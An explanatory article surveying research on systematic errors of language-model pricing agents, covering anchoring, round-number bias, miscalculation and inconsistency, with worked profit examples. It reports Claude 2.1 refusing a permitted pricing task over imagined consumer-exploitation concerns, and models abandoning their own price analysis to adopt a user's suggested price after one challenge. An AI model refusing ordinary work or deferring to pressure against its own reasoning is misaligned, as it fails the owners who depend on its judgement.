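# Systematic errors in language model agents' economic optimization and pricing decisions

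## What a pricing agent has to get right

A pricing agent is a language model that repeatedly uses market data to choose a price, then submits it through software tools or a fixed form. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. Older pricing software uses a formula for profit or a fixed rule for learning from sales. A pricing agent instead receives its goal from its owner in ordinary words and returns a price as text. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how close that price comes to the most profitable one. They look mainly for systematic error, or bias, which is the part of the error that remains after averaging over many runs.

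Firms now hand pricing decisions to language models because the models come already trained. Simple learning algorithms, by contrast, needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle in the simulated markets of *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026). *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu as recent adopters of generative-AI pricing.

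### How a language model becomes a pricing agent

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the software around it must supply all the information it needs each time. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, each period begins with a prompt that gives the model its goal, which is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", along with the unit cost and a price ceiling above which no customer would buy. The prompt also includes two files of notes that the model wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights, and a table of the last 100 periods with the agent's own prices, sales and profits and any rival's prices.

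The model writes its observations, new plans and new insights, in that order, and then its price, "just the number, nothing else". Software reads the price, calculates sales from a demand formula hidden from the model, adds a row to the table and starts the next period. A run lasts 300 periods.

GPT-4 set prices more reliably when it could keep notes between periods. In a market with no rivals, all 12 runs settled at the best price when it kept both its plans and insights files, but only 6 of 12 did when both were wiped every period. Wiping just one file made almost no difference (11 of 12 without plans, 12 of 12 without insights), so the agent seems to need some memory, but not a particular kind. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer agents usually have built-in memory, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

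The price ceiling in the prompt is a less obvious hazard. It has little bearing on what to charge, but it can pull the agent's price towards it, an error called anchoring. Fish and colleagues set the ceiling at 2.34 times the price that would maximize the sellers' joint profit.

Other designs split the work differently. In *EconEvals*, a set of economic tests by Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), the model uses separate tools to fetch past prices and sales, read notes, write notes, and set the price, which moves the market on a period. Bichler and colleagues also tried a cheaper design that calls the model only every 25 periods. The model reads a summary of past results and returns a probability for each price on a list, and ordinary software draws the actual prices from those probabilities. They found that the choice of design changed where prices settled in their markets. An error that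 appears in one design may therefore be absent from another that uses the same model.

### The best price, and what it costs to miss it

Demand is the quantity customers buy at each price. Marginal cost is what one more unit costs the seller. Profit is the margin on each unit (price minus cost) times the number of units sold. The optimal price earns the most profit given the true demand, the costs and the prices of any rivals.

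Take a shop with no rivals whose sales per period are 100 − 10p, where p is the price in dollars, and whose unit cost is $2.60. Profit is then

(p − 2.60)(100 − 10p) = 136.90 − 10(p − 6.30)²

The squared term can only reduce profit, so profit is highest when that term is zero. The shop then charges $6.30, sells 37 units and earns $136.90. At any other price p, it earns 10(p − 6.30)² dollars less.

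| Price | Units sold | Profit | Loss against the best price | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 40 | $136.00 | $0.90 | 99.3% |
| $6.30 | 37 | $136.90 | none | 100% |
| $7.00 | 30 | $132.00 | $4.90 | 96.4% |
| $7.55 | 24.5 | $121.28 | $15.63 | 88.6% |
| $10.00 | 0 | $0.00 | $136.90 | 0% |

The agent in the $7.55 row has demand slightly wrong. It takes sales to be 100 − 8p, so it thinks adding a dollar to the price drives away 8 customers, when the true figure is 10. $7.55 would be the best price if that were true, so the agent's only mistake is its estimate of demand. The opposite error does less harm. An agent that puts the slope at 12 charges about $5.47 and loses $6.94.

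Lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error, so small errors lose little. A price of $6.50 loses the shop 40 cents. One customer more or less at that price changes profit by $3.90, almost ten times as much, so a shop with ordinary day-to-day variation in sales would have trouble detecting the loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the same problem for any seller who has to learn demand by selling, since prices farther from the optimum reveal more about demand but lose more profit.

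Regret is the profit lost compared with the best choice the seller could have made, usually summed over a run. An agent that charges $7 for 100 periods has a regret of $490. Efficiency is the profit earned divided by the profit of the best possible policy. A seller who has to learn about demand can't avoid some regret. Rawat reports Kleinberg and Leighton's 2003 result that if the seller knows almost nothing about demand, even the best learning method has a worst-case regret that grows with the square root of the number of customers. After 10,000 customers, that regret is roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue.

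Efficiency figures from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines the best possible result differently. *EconEvals* scores pricing by dividing the agent's profit by that of a seller who knows the demand formula. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai et al., 2026) uses a stricter benchmark in Bazaar, a simulated market in which an agent bids against three rival merchants for 24 customers with hidden tastes. It compares the agent's earnings with those of a merchant who knew every customer's tastes and exactly which offer it had to beat. No real merchant could earn that much, and the best of eleven models earned less than a third of it.

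When a seller has a rival, its best price depends on what the rival charges. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit, or the profit of a single seller, so it is $6.30 in the running example. In a small market that Rawat simulates, each of two firms has a unit cost of 1 and sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price). The competitive price is 4 and gives each firm a profit of 18. If both charged 5.50, they would earn 20.25 each, but a firm whose rival charges 5.50 earns the most in that round by charging about 4.38. When the goods are identical, competition pushes the Nash price down to about marginal cost. A price above the competitive level may be a mistake, or it may be part of a pattern that keeps both sellers' prices high, which is the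 concern about collusion.

### Steady error and inconsistency

An agent that faces the same market twice may charge two different prices. Its average loss then has two sources, and the loss formula separates them. Write m for the agent's average price over many runs. Each miss, p − 6.30, is the sum of (p − m), the distance of that run from the agent's own average, and (m − 6.30), the distance of the average from the optimum. Square the sum and average over runs. The cross term vanishes, because the distances from an average cancel out, and what remains is

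expected loss = 10 × (bias² + variance)

where bias is m − 6.30 and variance is the average squared distance of the runs from m.

Suppose an agent charges $6.50, $7.00 and $7.50 equally often. Its losses at those prices are $0.40, $4.90 and $14.40, or $6.57 on average. The average price of $7.00 is $0.70 too high, and this bias accounts for $4.90 of the average loss. Inconsistency accounts for the other $1.67, about a quarter of the total. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calls that share "error-incoherence" and measures it by giving one fixed model the same task many times.

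The split matters because bias and variance need different fixes. If a shop asks this agent for ten prices and posts their average, the variance falls to a tenth and the expected loss drops to about $5.07. Bias keeps the expected loss from dropping below $4.90, however many prices the shop averages. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because these agents can't return to an earlier state and try again. Pricing is one of the easier cases because a shop can collect several suggestions before it posts a price.

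The formula stops holding at $10, where demand reaches zero. Above that price the shop sells nothing and loses its entire $136.90 profit, whether it charges $11 or $1,000, but the loss given by the formula keeps rising. An agent that charges $6.30 nine times out of ten and $20 the tenth time loses $13.69 on average. The formula gives $187.69, which is more than the shop could earn at any price. One absurd price in a set of runs can therefore badly distort an estimate of the dollars lost to variance, so it is safer to count such prices separately. For curved demand, such as the logit models that many experiments use, the formula holds only approximately and only near the best price.

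### Four suspected errors

Overpricing means charging more than the optimal price, the one that maximizes the seller's own profit, and underpricing means charging less. Losses to customers have to be assessed separately. The shop is not overpricing at $6.30, even though that is more than twice its cost. Agents cannot be assumed to overprice in every setting. In Bazaar, more thinking effort tended to shift a model's errors from losing customers it could have won towards winning them at too low a price. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of its auctions there but earned less than Claude Opus 4.6, which won about 68% and took a larger margin on each.

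Round-number bias means choosing figures such as multiples of 5 more often than the problem warrants. Pricing agents may have this bias, but the evidence comes from related tasks. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice, found that without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models allocated to investments were multiples of 5. With search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family but barely changed for the older GPT-4o. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found the reverse when the task was just to pick a number from a range up to 100. Models tuned to follow instructions almost never chose a multiple of 10, although the same kind of model before tuning did not avoid them. The bias seems to depend on the task as much as on the model, and neither result establishes whether it occurs in pricing.

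In the running market, the loss from rounding depends on how coarse it is. Rounding to the nearest dollar gives $6 and costs 90 cents, rounding up to $7 costs $4.90, and rounding to the nearest multiple of $5 costs $16.90. Rounding is easy to miss when errors are averaged across markets with different optimal prices. Rounding to the nearest dollar raises some prices and lowers others, so the average error is close to zero even though the error within each market is constant. Loose tests can also miss it. Fish and colleagues count a run as having found the best price if nearly all of its late prices are within 5% of it, which is sensible for their purpose, but an agent that always charged $6 here would pass.

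The agent that works with a slope of 8 has calculated demand wrongly. Unlike rounding, this error shows up in the agent's forecasts. At $7.55 the agent expects to sell 39.6 units and sells 24.5. If it writes its forecasts in its notes, both the agent and a researcher can compare them with actual sales. These categories overlap, because a miscalculation may well make an agent overprice, in which case the overpricing is a symptom of the faulty slope.

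Run-to-run variation is the spread of an agent's choices when the same task is run again. Some spread is normal because language models choose their words partly at random. Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to inconsistency rises with the length of a model's reasoning and the number of actions it takes. Their tasks, which included exam questions and software repairs, did not involve pricing, but the effect could also appear in a pricing loop that runs for several hundred periods. In Bazaar, Grok 4.2 averaged a profit of $1,554 over ten runs with a spread of $612, but some of that spread came from the market, because each run also drew new behaviour for the rivals and a new timetable for shifts in demand.

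### Experiments and bad goals

A seller may have good reason to charge a price away from the optimum, because it has to learn demand somehow. Rawat recounts an old insight from the economist Michael Rothschild that a seller who always charges whatever looks best today can stay at a wrong price forever, because it learns nothing about demand at other prices.

In the running market, suppose the agent with the faulty slope of 8 adjusts its demand curve after every period to fit the latest sales, but never changes the slope. Within a few periods it settles at about $6.71. Its forecast there is exactly right, at 32.9 units, so its latest sales don't reveal that it earns $1.69 less per period than it could. If it tries $8 once, it sells 20 units, and the two points together give the true slope of 10. (If sales had no noise, a much smaller price change would be enough.) The trial earns $27.21 less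 than staying at $6.71 would have, and the better price makes that up in 17 periods. The trial is therefore worthwhile in period 5 of 100 but not in period 95, when too few periods remain to recover the lost profit.

Researchers therefore have to look at when an odd price occurs and whether the agent uses the result to set later prices. Some of Fish and colleagues' prompts explicitly told the agent to explore, even with risky prices. *EconEvals* leaves the first 50 of 100 periods out of the pricing score, so the agent can experiment then without lowering its score. The score therefore measures what the agent has learned, but not the profit a real shop would lose during those experiments.

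*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. If the system did not know that its outputs would do harm, the paper calls it a mistake. The agent with the wrong slope is making a mistake in this sense, because its goal matches the shop's but its calculation is wrong. However, the paper's definition of "knowingly" also covers an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training, so a trained-in leaning towards high prices might count as misalignment even if the model never reasons about it.

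An agent's price alone may not show which fault it has. An agent that maximizes revenue and ignores cost charges $5, and so does one that tries to maximize profit but rounds to the nearest multiple of $5. Both earn $16.90 less than the maximum profit. Their prices differ if demand rises to 120 − 10p, because the first agent moves to $6 while the second stays at $5. An agent that maximizes profit correctly would charge $7.30.

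A model sometimes says in its output why it did not complete a pricing task. When Fish and colleagues had several models set prices for a shop without rivals, two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended within six periods because the model refused to continue. In one refusal, it said its advice might help to manipulate prices or exploit consumers. Only the third run, which finished but settled on a price that was not the best, is evidence about the model's skill at pricing.

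## Single-question tests: anchors, round numbers and calculation

The simplest test of a model's economic skill is to ask it one question and compare its answer with a computed one, such as the best price for a known demand formula. If the question has no single right answer, researchers can ask it twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, and check whether the answer changes.

### Suggested prices

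Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), took the second route. They told two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini (which they call Claude and ChatGPT), to act as a senior pricing strategist and recommend a launch price for a premium T-shirt sold online. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a minimum gross margin of 50–60%, a cost of $25–40 to win each customer, and the price ranges of three classes of rival shirt. Across 1,000 runs each with no suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and ChatGPT $56.97, with a standard deviation of about $5 for both.

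In the first experiment, the brief also included a sentence with a price that someone had suggested. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tried eight prices and seven sources, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, with 300 runs per combination. In the second experiment, the model gave its own price first. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the suggestion and its source. The study produced more than 350,000 recommendations, which makes its results precise, but they were all for the same T-shirt.

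The table averages over the seven sources. The suggestions of $65 and $58 are the models' own median prices.

| Suggested price (Claude / ChatGPT) | Average shift when suggested first: Claude | ChatGPT | Adopted exactly after one challenge: Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
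| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

When a plausible suggested price came first, Claude moved its own price a little under half of the way toward it. For example, a suggestion of $78, which was $14.29 above Claude's usual average, raised its price by $6.41. Claude moved a smaller fraction of the way toward more distant suggestions, and almost none of the way toward $1,000.

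A suggestion of $70 raised ChatGPT's price much more than a suggestion of $47 lowered it, but even a suggestion of $58, its own median, raised its recommendation by $3.55. If we subtract that amount from both shifts, the pulls towards $47 and $70 are almost equal, at $8.06 and $7.87. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised its price a little in response to any plausible suggestion, and also moved it towards the suggested number. The general increase is hard to explain, and it was largest, at $6.07, when the $58 suggestion came from an intern.

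Some movement towards a suggested price is reasonable. A consulting firm's price may contain information that the brief lacks, and the T-shirt has no known best price from which to measure a loss. The effect of timing is harder to defend. Claude adopted a suggested $78 exactly in 14.8% of runs when it read the suggestion before answering, and in 97.5% when the same suggestion followed its answer. The challenge also hinted that the user disagreed, so Claude may have been deferring to the user rather than revising its view of the market, although a shop that posts the price earns the same profit either way. Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the change to a single "Are you sure?", but their message always restated the price, so the experiment doesn't show what the question would do alone.

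Timing also changed how much the source of a suggestion mattered. The source affected Claude mainly when the suggestion came before its answer, and ChatGPT mainly when it came afterwards as a challenge. When the suggestion came first, Claude's answer moved $7.92 towards $52 if the source was McKinsey and $2.66 if it was an intern, while ChatGPT's moved about $11 towards $70 whatever the source. When challenged, Claude adopted $52 at least 99% of the time for every source, while ChatGPT adopted $47 in 63% of cases for McKinsey and 4% for the intern.

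If a model rejected the suggested price, the user repeated it up to four more times, more firmly each time. Claude eventually accepted $160 in 83% of conversations but $10 in only 13%, while ChatGPT never accepted either price. Claude probably accepted $10 less often because comparing it with the $12 unit cost is enough to reject it, whereas rejecting $160 requires judging what customers will pay. If so, pressure from a user is more likely to make Claude overprice than sell below cost.

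The first experiment's results changed little when the briefs gave vaguer figures or left out the margin target and acquisition cost. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash in that experiment. They found its answers unreliable but largely unaffected by suggestions, and left it out of the main analysis. Suggested prices therefore do not appear to move every model.

### Beliefs and preferences

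Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models a wider range of questions, with 100 runs per question. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how likely something is, and six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble. The researchers compared each answer with a rational norm and with the answer most people gave in the original psychology experiments.

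Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. One question tested anchoring by asking for an estimate of a percentage. On that question, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered rationally in all 100 runs, Llama 3 70B showed the human bias in all 100, and Claude 3 Opus showed it in 57.

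On preference questions, newer and larger models tended to answer less rationally and more like people. One question gives the model $1,000 and then offers either $500 for certain or an even chance of winning $1,000. Another gives it $2,000 and then offers either a certain loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in every run, while Llama 3 70B took the certain amount in both versions. Across the six questions, Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is part of the cause, but they did not test this.

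None of the 16 questions involved setting a price, but the twin gambles could matter to a pricing agent. A trial price can be described as a certain small loss now or as a chance of higher profit later. An agent that treats equivalent descriptions differently might run or skip the trial depending on the wording.

Bini and colleagues also asked models to forecast a series from a chart of 40 past values, a task closer to reading a sales table. In each series, a fixed share of any departure from normal carried over to the next period. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if that share were larger than it was. Suppose a seller's sales are 20 units above normal and one-fifth of the excess carries over. The right forecast is 4 units above normal. A model that assumes half carries over forecasts 10, and may raise the price too high as a result. The larger models were close to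 right one period ahead but made the same mistake five periods ahead. Giving them more detail about how the series worked made their one-period forecasts worse.

All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, so these error rates are probably out of date. The psychology questions come from famous papers, so the models may have recalled some correct answers rather than reasoned their way to them. Telling the models to act as a rational investor improved their answers only slightly.

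### Round numbers

In *One Size Fits None*, where 89–100% of portfolio percentages were multiples of 5 without web search, a bias index measures the excess. GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models built portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. If a model chose evenly among whole percentages, one in five would be a multiple of 5, so the index is

b = (share of multiples of 5 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20)

The measure of excess rounding is 0 when there is none and 1 when every figure is a multiple of 5. The highest share of multiples of 5 in the GPT-5.4 family, 97%, gives (0.97 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.96. The family's lowest share with web search, 63%, gives 0.54.

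The index probably overstates how strongly models favor round numbers. The percentages in a portfolio must add up to 100, so if all but one are multiples of 5, the last must be too. An even choice among whole numbers is also an odd standard for investment advice, since few clients would gain much from holding 19% of something instead of 20%. The index measures how often a model rounds, not how much rounding costs the client.

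In the random-number study, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tuned models avoided multiples of 10. The study calculated the probability of every number directly instead of counting answers, which showed that the skew came mostly from the models and only slightly from the software that samples their words. The tuned models also almost never chose either end of the range. If the same pattern holds for prices, an agent told to pick trial prices at random would rarely try the extremes, where it could learn the most about demand.

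Most of the evidence on rounding therefore concerns portfolio percentages and arbitrary integers. The T-shirt experiment offers a little direct evidence about prices. Without a suggestion, 33% of Claude's recommendations were exactly $65, whereas a bell curve of whole-dollar prices with the same average and spread would put only about 8% there. ChatGPT's median was $58, which is not a multiple of 5. The shirt has no known best price, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude's frequent choice of $65 was a mistake.

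A round price can also be the best one, because customers often value things in round numbers. Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, used auction bids by people in the Philippines for six upgraded cocoa products. Bidders stated how much they would pay on top of the basic product's price of 44 pesos, and these amounts clustered at multiples of 5. Demand drops sharply just above such a cluster, so the most profitable price is often exactly at one.

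Suppose 30 customers would pay up to $20, another 40 up to $25 and another 30 up to $30, and each unit costs the seller $10.

| Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $24 | 70 | $980 |
| $25 | 70 | $1,050 |
| $26 | 30 | $480 |
| $30 | 30 | $600 |

This seller loses $70 by charging $1 too little and $570 by charging $1 too much. In the smooth market of the earlier examples, where a shop sells 100 − 10p units at price p and each unit costs it $2.60, a $1 error in either direction loses $10.

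The seller also has to know which number customers round. In the Philippine data, customers rounded the extra payment, so demand dropped at total prices ending in 4 or 9. A seller who rounded 69 pesos up to 70 would lose every customer whose limit was 69.

Baek and colleagues had models imitate the bidders, and ordinary software then chose the price that would earn the most from the imitated bids. With the simplest prompt and product costs of up to 32 pesos, average efficiency was 92% with GPT-4o's bids, 72% with random bids and 88% with a sample of five real bids. Baek and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the models' habit of answering in multiples of 5, as people do. When costs ranged up to 100 pesos, the same GPT-4o bids did slightly worse than random ones. People's bids may cluster at multiples of 5 partly because they were asked to name a figure, which shoppers who see a price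 tag don't have to do.

### Slips, formulas and assumptions

A model can identify the right objective and still get the price wrong because it makes an arithmetic error, uses a formula that doesn't fit the problem or makes a false assumption about demand. In the smooth market, the best price is halfway between the $2.60 unit cost and the $10 price at which sales stop, or (10 + 2.60) / 2 = $6.30. The table gives an invented example of each error.

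| Error | What the agent does | Price | Profit lost | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Halves 12.60 and gets 6.80 | $6.80 | $2.50 | A calculator removes it |
| Wrong formula | Sets the price for a 50% gross margin | $5.20 | $12.10 | The price stays the same when demand changes |
| Wrong assumption | Thinks each extra dollar loses 8 customers instead of 10 | $7.55 | $15.63 | The true demand formula removes it |

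In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested mainly for slips and wrong formulas, using questions that supply the necessary facts. They gave 27 models a total of 21,000 multiple-choice questions on topics such as deriving demand and finding the amount of labour that maximizes a firm's profit. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was among the best on every topic. Most of the other large models did poorly on at least a few topics.

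Raman and colleagues found that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently miscalculated deadweight loss, the value lost when a price above marginal cost prevents worthwhile sales. The models used incorrect formulas and misinterpreted marginal cost. In the smooth market, the shop sells 37 units at $6.30 and would sell 74 at its cost of $2.60. The lost value is the area of a triangle, ½ × 3.70 × 37 = $68.45. A model that omits the ½ gets $136.90, which equals the shop's profit. A model that sets marginal cost to zero gets $198.45.

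Some models answered a simpler or different question than the one asked. An example would be giving the price with the highest revenue when the question asked for the one with the highest profit. Others worked backwards from the answer choices. With options of $5, $6.30, $7.55 and $10, a model could find the best price by calculating the profit at each, without knowing how to derive it. STEER-ME also treats firms as price takers, which choose how much to produce at a price the market sets, so a perfect score would not show that a model can set prices. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

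Arithmetic slips need not be random, and those that favour certain digits would count as bias. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links some numerical errors to the digits in training text. In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The paper traces a digit bias in models to one type of layer in the network, and an adjustment there corrected some wrong answers.

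The wording of a question can introduce a false assumption about demand. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes a single-question test that gives the model a complete demand formula for two products and asks for the prices with the highest joint profit. The prompt labels one parameter, set to 0.1, as the "price elasticity of demand". An elasticity of 0.1 would mean that a 1% price rise cuts sales by only 0.1%, so raising the price would almost always increase profit. In the formula, however, a low value of this parameter makes buyers very sensitive to price. For a product with a price of 1.5 and 30% of buyers, a 1% price rise would cut sales by about 10%. A model that relied on the label instead of the formula would set prices far too high.

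Correct arithmetic can also make a weak assumption look sound. In one of the T-shirt conversations, Claude recommended $48 and then switched to an intern's $160 after a single challenge. It reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and pointed out that the gross margin would be 92.5%. That figure is right, since (160 − 12) / 160 = 0.925, so a manager who checked only the arithmetic would have found no error. But the margin on each shirt doesn't indicate how many will sell, and the brief had placed the shirt in the $40–95 class.

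A model may also neglect facts in its prompt. *One Size Fits None* used a statistical model to predict how much GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 put into shares for clients. The clients' stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5.4, while income had little weight. A pricing agent could neglect its costs in the same way, and a tester would notice only by changing the costs and asking again.

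### What feedback changes

An agent that posts a price sees how much it sells, which may lead it to correct a mistake or keep it. A $160 T-shirt would probably sell badly, and an agent with sales data might soon cut the price. The agent with the faulty slope, which settled at $6.71, saw no such sign of its mistake in its sales. A single question that includes the complete demand formula cannot test whether an agent would try another price to check its beliefs, because the formula already tells it how much it would sell at any price.

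The cost of an anchor also depends on how long it stays in the prompt. Suppose an agent in the smooth market can work out the best price, $6.30, but always moves 45% of the way from it toward a number in its prompt, roughly as Claude did with plausible T-shirt prices. If that number is a $10 price ceiling repeated every period, the agent always charges about $7.97 and loses $2,772 over 100 periods. If the number is the agent's own previous price, starting at $10, the error shrinks by more than half each period and the total loss is only about $35. Both agents would charge $7.97 the first time, so a single-question test could not distinguish them.

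## Selling when the best price can be computed

In a simulated market, researchers write the demand formula themselves, so they can hide it from the agent and still calculate the price it should have charged, a benchmark the T-shirt experiment lacked.

### Finding one fixed price

Studies of competing pricing agents often start with a shop that has no rivals, because a model that can't find the best price there is a poor subject for experiments on strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues ran this check on five models, with three runs of 300 periods each. In the version where a unit costs $1, the hidden formula is

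units sold = 100 / (1 + e^(4(p − 2)))

Sales fall slowly at low prices, steeply around $2, and flatten out near zero above $3. The best price is about $1.80.

| Price | Units sold | Profit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.33 | 93.6 | $30.88 | 56% |
| $1.50 | 88.1 | $44.04 | 80% |
| $1.80 | 69.0 | $55.20 | 100% |
| $1.82 | 67.3 | $55.15 | 99.9% |
| $2.20 | 31.0 | $37.20 | 67% |
| $5.00 | almost 0 | almost $0 | 0% |

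*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* used the same market to test a fairly small open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the published run, the agent opened with prices between $1.33 and $1.50. It then tried some prices as high as $5, with the stated aim of "testing the upper bound of willingness-to-pay". By period 224 it had settled at $1.82, about 1% above the optimum.

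The final error costs only about 5 cents per period, but the search was expensive. Each period at $1.33 cost $24, and each period at $5 cost the whole $55. Testing $5 also reveals little about demand, which is already practically zero at $4. A trial at $2.20 would still have earned $37 and revealed much more about demand near the best price. If each period were a day, the agent would have needed more than seven months to settle on a price.

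The same model did well when it received the demand formula for a two-product shop, in the test whose prompt wrongly labels one parameter as the price elasticity of demand. It priced each product within 5% of the optimum in 48 of 50 runs, so the label rarely misled it. However, 5% is a loose standard in that market, where a unit costs $3 and the best price is about $3.15. An agent that charged $3 would have passed but made no profit. The same standard is reasonable in the one-product market above, where a 5% pricing error reduces profit by at most 2%.

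Of the five models that Fish and colleagues tested, only GPT-4 passed. It came close to the best price within 100 periods in all three runs, then earned at least 99% of the possible profit in 96% of the remaining periods. Claude Instant settled on a stable price in every run, but the price was always wrong. GPT-3.5 settled in only one run, also at a wrong price, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed to produce usable answers. Claude Instant's result is the clearest case of steady error in the group, and an owner who checked only for erratic prices would have missed it.

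Those models are now very old. In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues repeated the check on seven later ones before testing for collusive tendencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 passed all three runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none, even though it was newer than most of the models that passed. The pass rule may partly explain this. It requires nearly all late prices to lie within 5% of the optimum, so an agent fails if it settles on a wrong price, but also if it knows the best price and keeps experimenting.

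### When the best price moves

The main pricing task in *EconEvals* changes demand in each of its 100 periods, so an agent cannot find the best price once and then repeat it. The changes follow a regular pattern, which the agent has to discover from its own prices, sales and profits.

Demand in this task follows a nested logit formula. Each customer buys one of the products or nothing, and a product attracts more buyers when its quality is high relative to its price. Products belong to categories, and those in the same category compete more directly. A seller with several products has to set their prices together, because cutting the price of one takes some sales from the others. The basic level has one product, the medium level four and the hard level ten.

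The movement comes from a scaling number α for each product. Demand depends on prices only through p/α, and so does profit:

profit from one product = (p/α − c) × q

Here c is the product's cost and q is the quantity sold. If α rises by 10%, the product's best price also rises by 10%, so the effect resembles inflation at a different rate for each product. In some instances α changes at a constant rate, by up to half its starting value over the run. In others it rises and falls in a regular cycle, by a quarter to a half of its starting value.

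Suppose the shop that sells 100 − 10p units at a cost of $2.60 faced the same kind of inflation, with customers' limits and its own cost both rising each period by 0.4% of their starting level. Its best price would climb from $6.30 to $7.56 after 50 periods and $8.82 after 100. A shop that stayed at $6.30 would still earn about 84% of the possible profit over the last 50 periods, the ones that are scored. A shop that followed the best price with a delay of 20 periods would earn about 99%. Responding slowly to steady inflation therefore loses little profit, at least in this invented market. A delay matters much more when the best price moves in a cycle, because a seller that lags by half a cycle charges its highest prices when it should be charging its lowest.

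Fish and colleagues ran eight models on 12 random instances at each level. A score of 100 means the agent earned as much as a seller who knew the formula.

| Model | Basic (1 product) | Medium (4) | Hard (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.8 | 53.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 88.2 | 74.2 | 49.4 |
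| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 74.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 77.9 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.8 | 84.5 | 71.9 |

Every model lost profit as the number of products grew. GPT-5, which had found the best price every time in a stable market, missed 11% of the possible profit with one moving product and 41% with ten. On the hard level, it also scored below GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning. With 12 instances per level, that reversal may be partly luck. Fish and colleagues found no two models that each beat the other by a statistically significant margin on different levels.

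Scores on the hard level rose by about 18 percentage points per year of release date. The gain was statistically clear, but release date accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs. Pricing improved much more slowly than the benchmark's other two tasks, which gained 41 and 50 points per year. The newest model in the comparison was released in November 2025. Another year of improvement at the same rate would raise its score on the hard level to about 90, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

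Gemini 3 Pro led because it followed the best price as it moved. In 10 of the 12 basic instances, its price closely anticipated changes in the best price, whereas GPT-5 adjusted far less effectively. The notes the two models wrote between periods show the same difference. Fish and colleagues used software to group similar paragraphs from these notes. The groups in which Gemini 3 Pro's notes were most common included estimates of a "drift rate" and a "cycle index". GPT-5's groups were more often about trying nearby prices and mentioned changing conditions less consistently.

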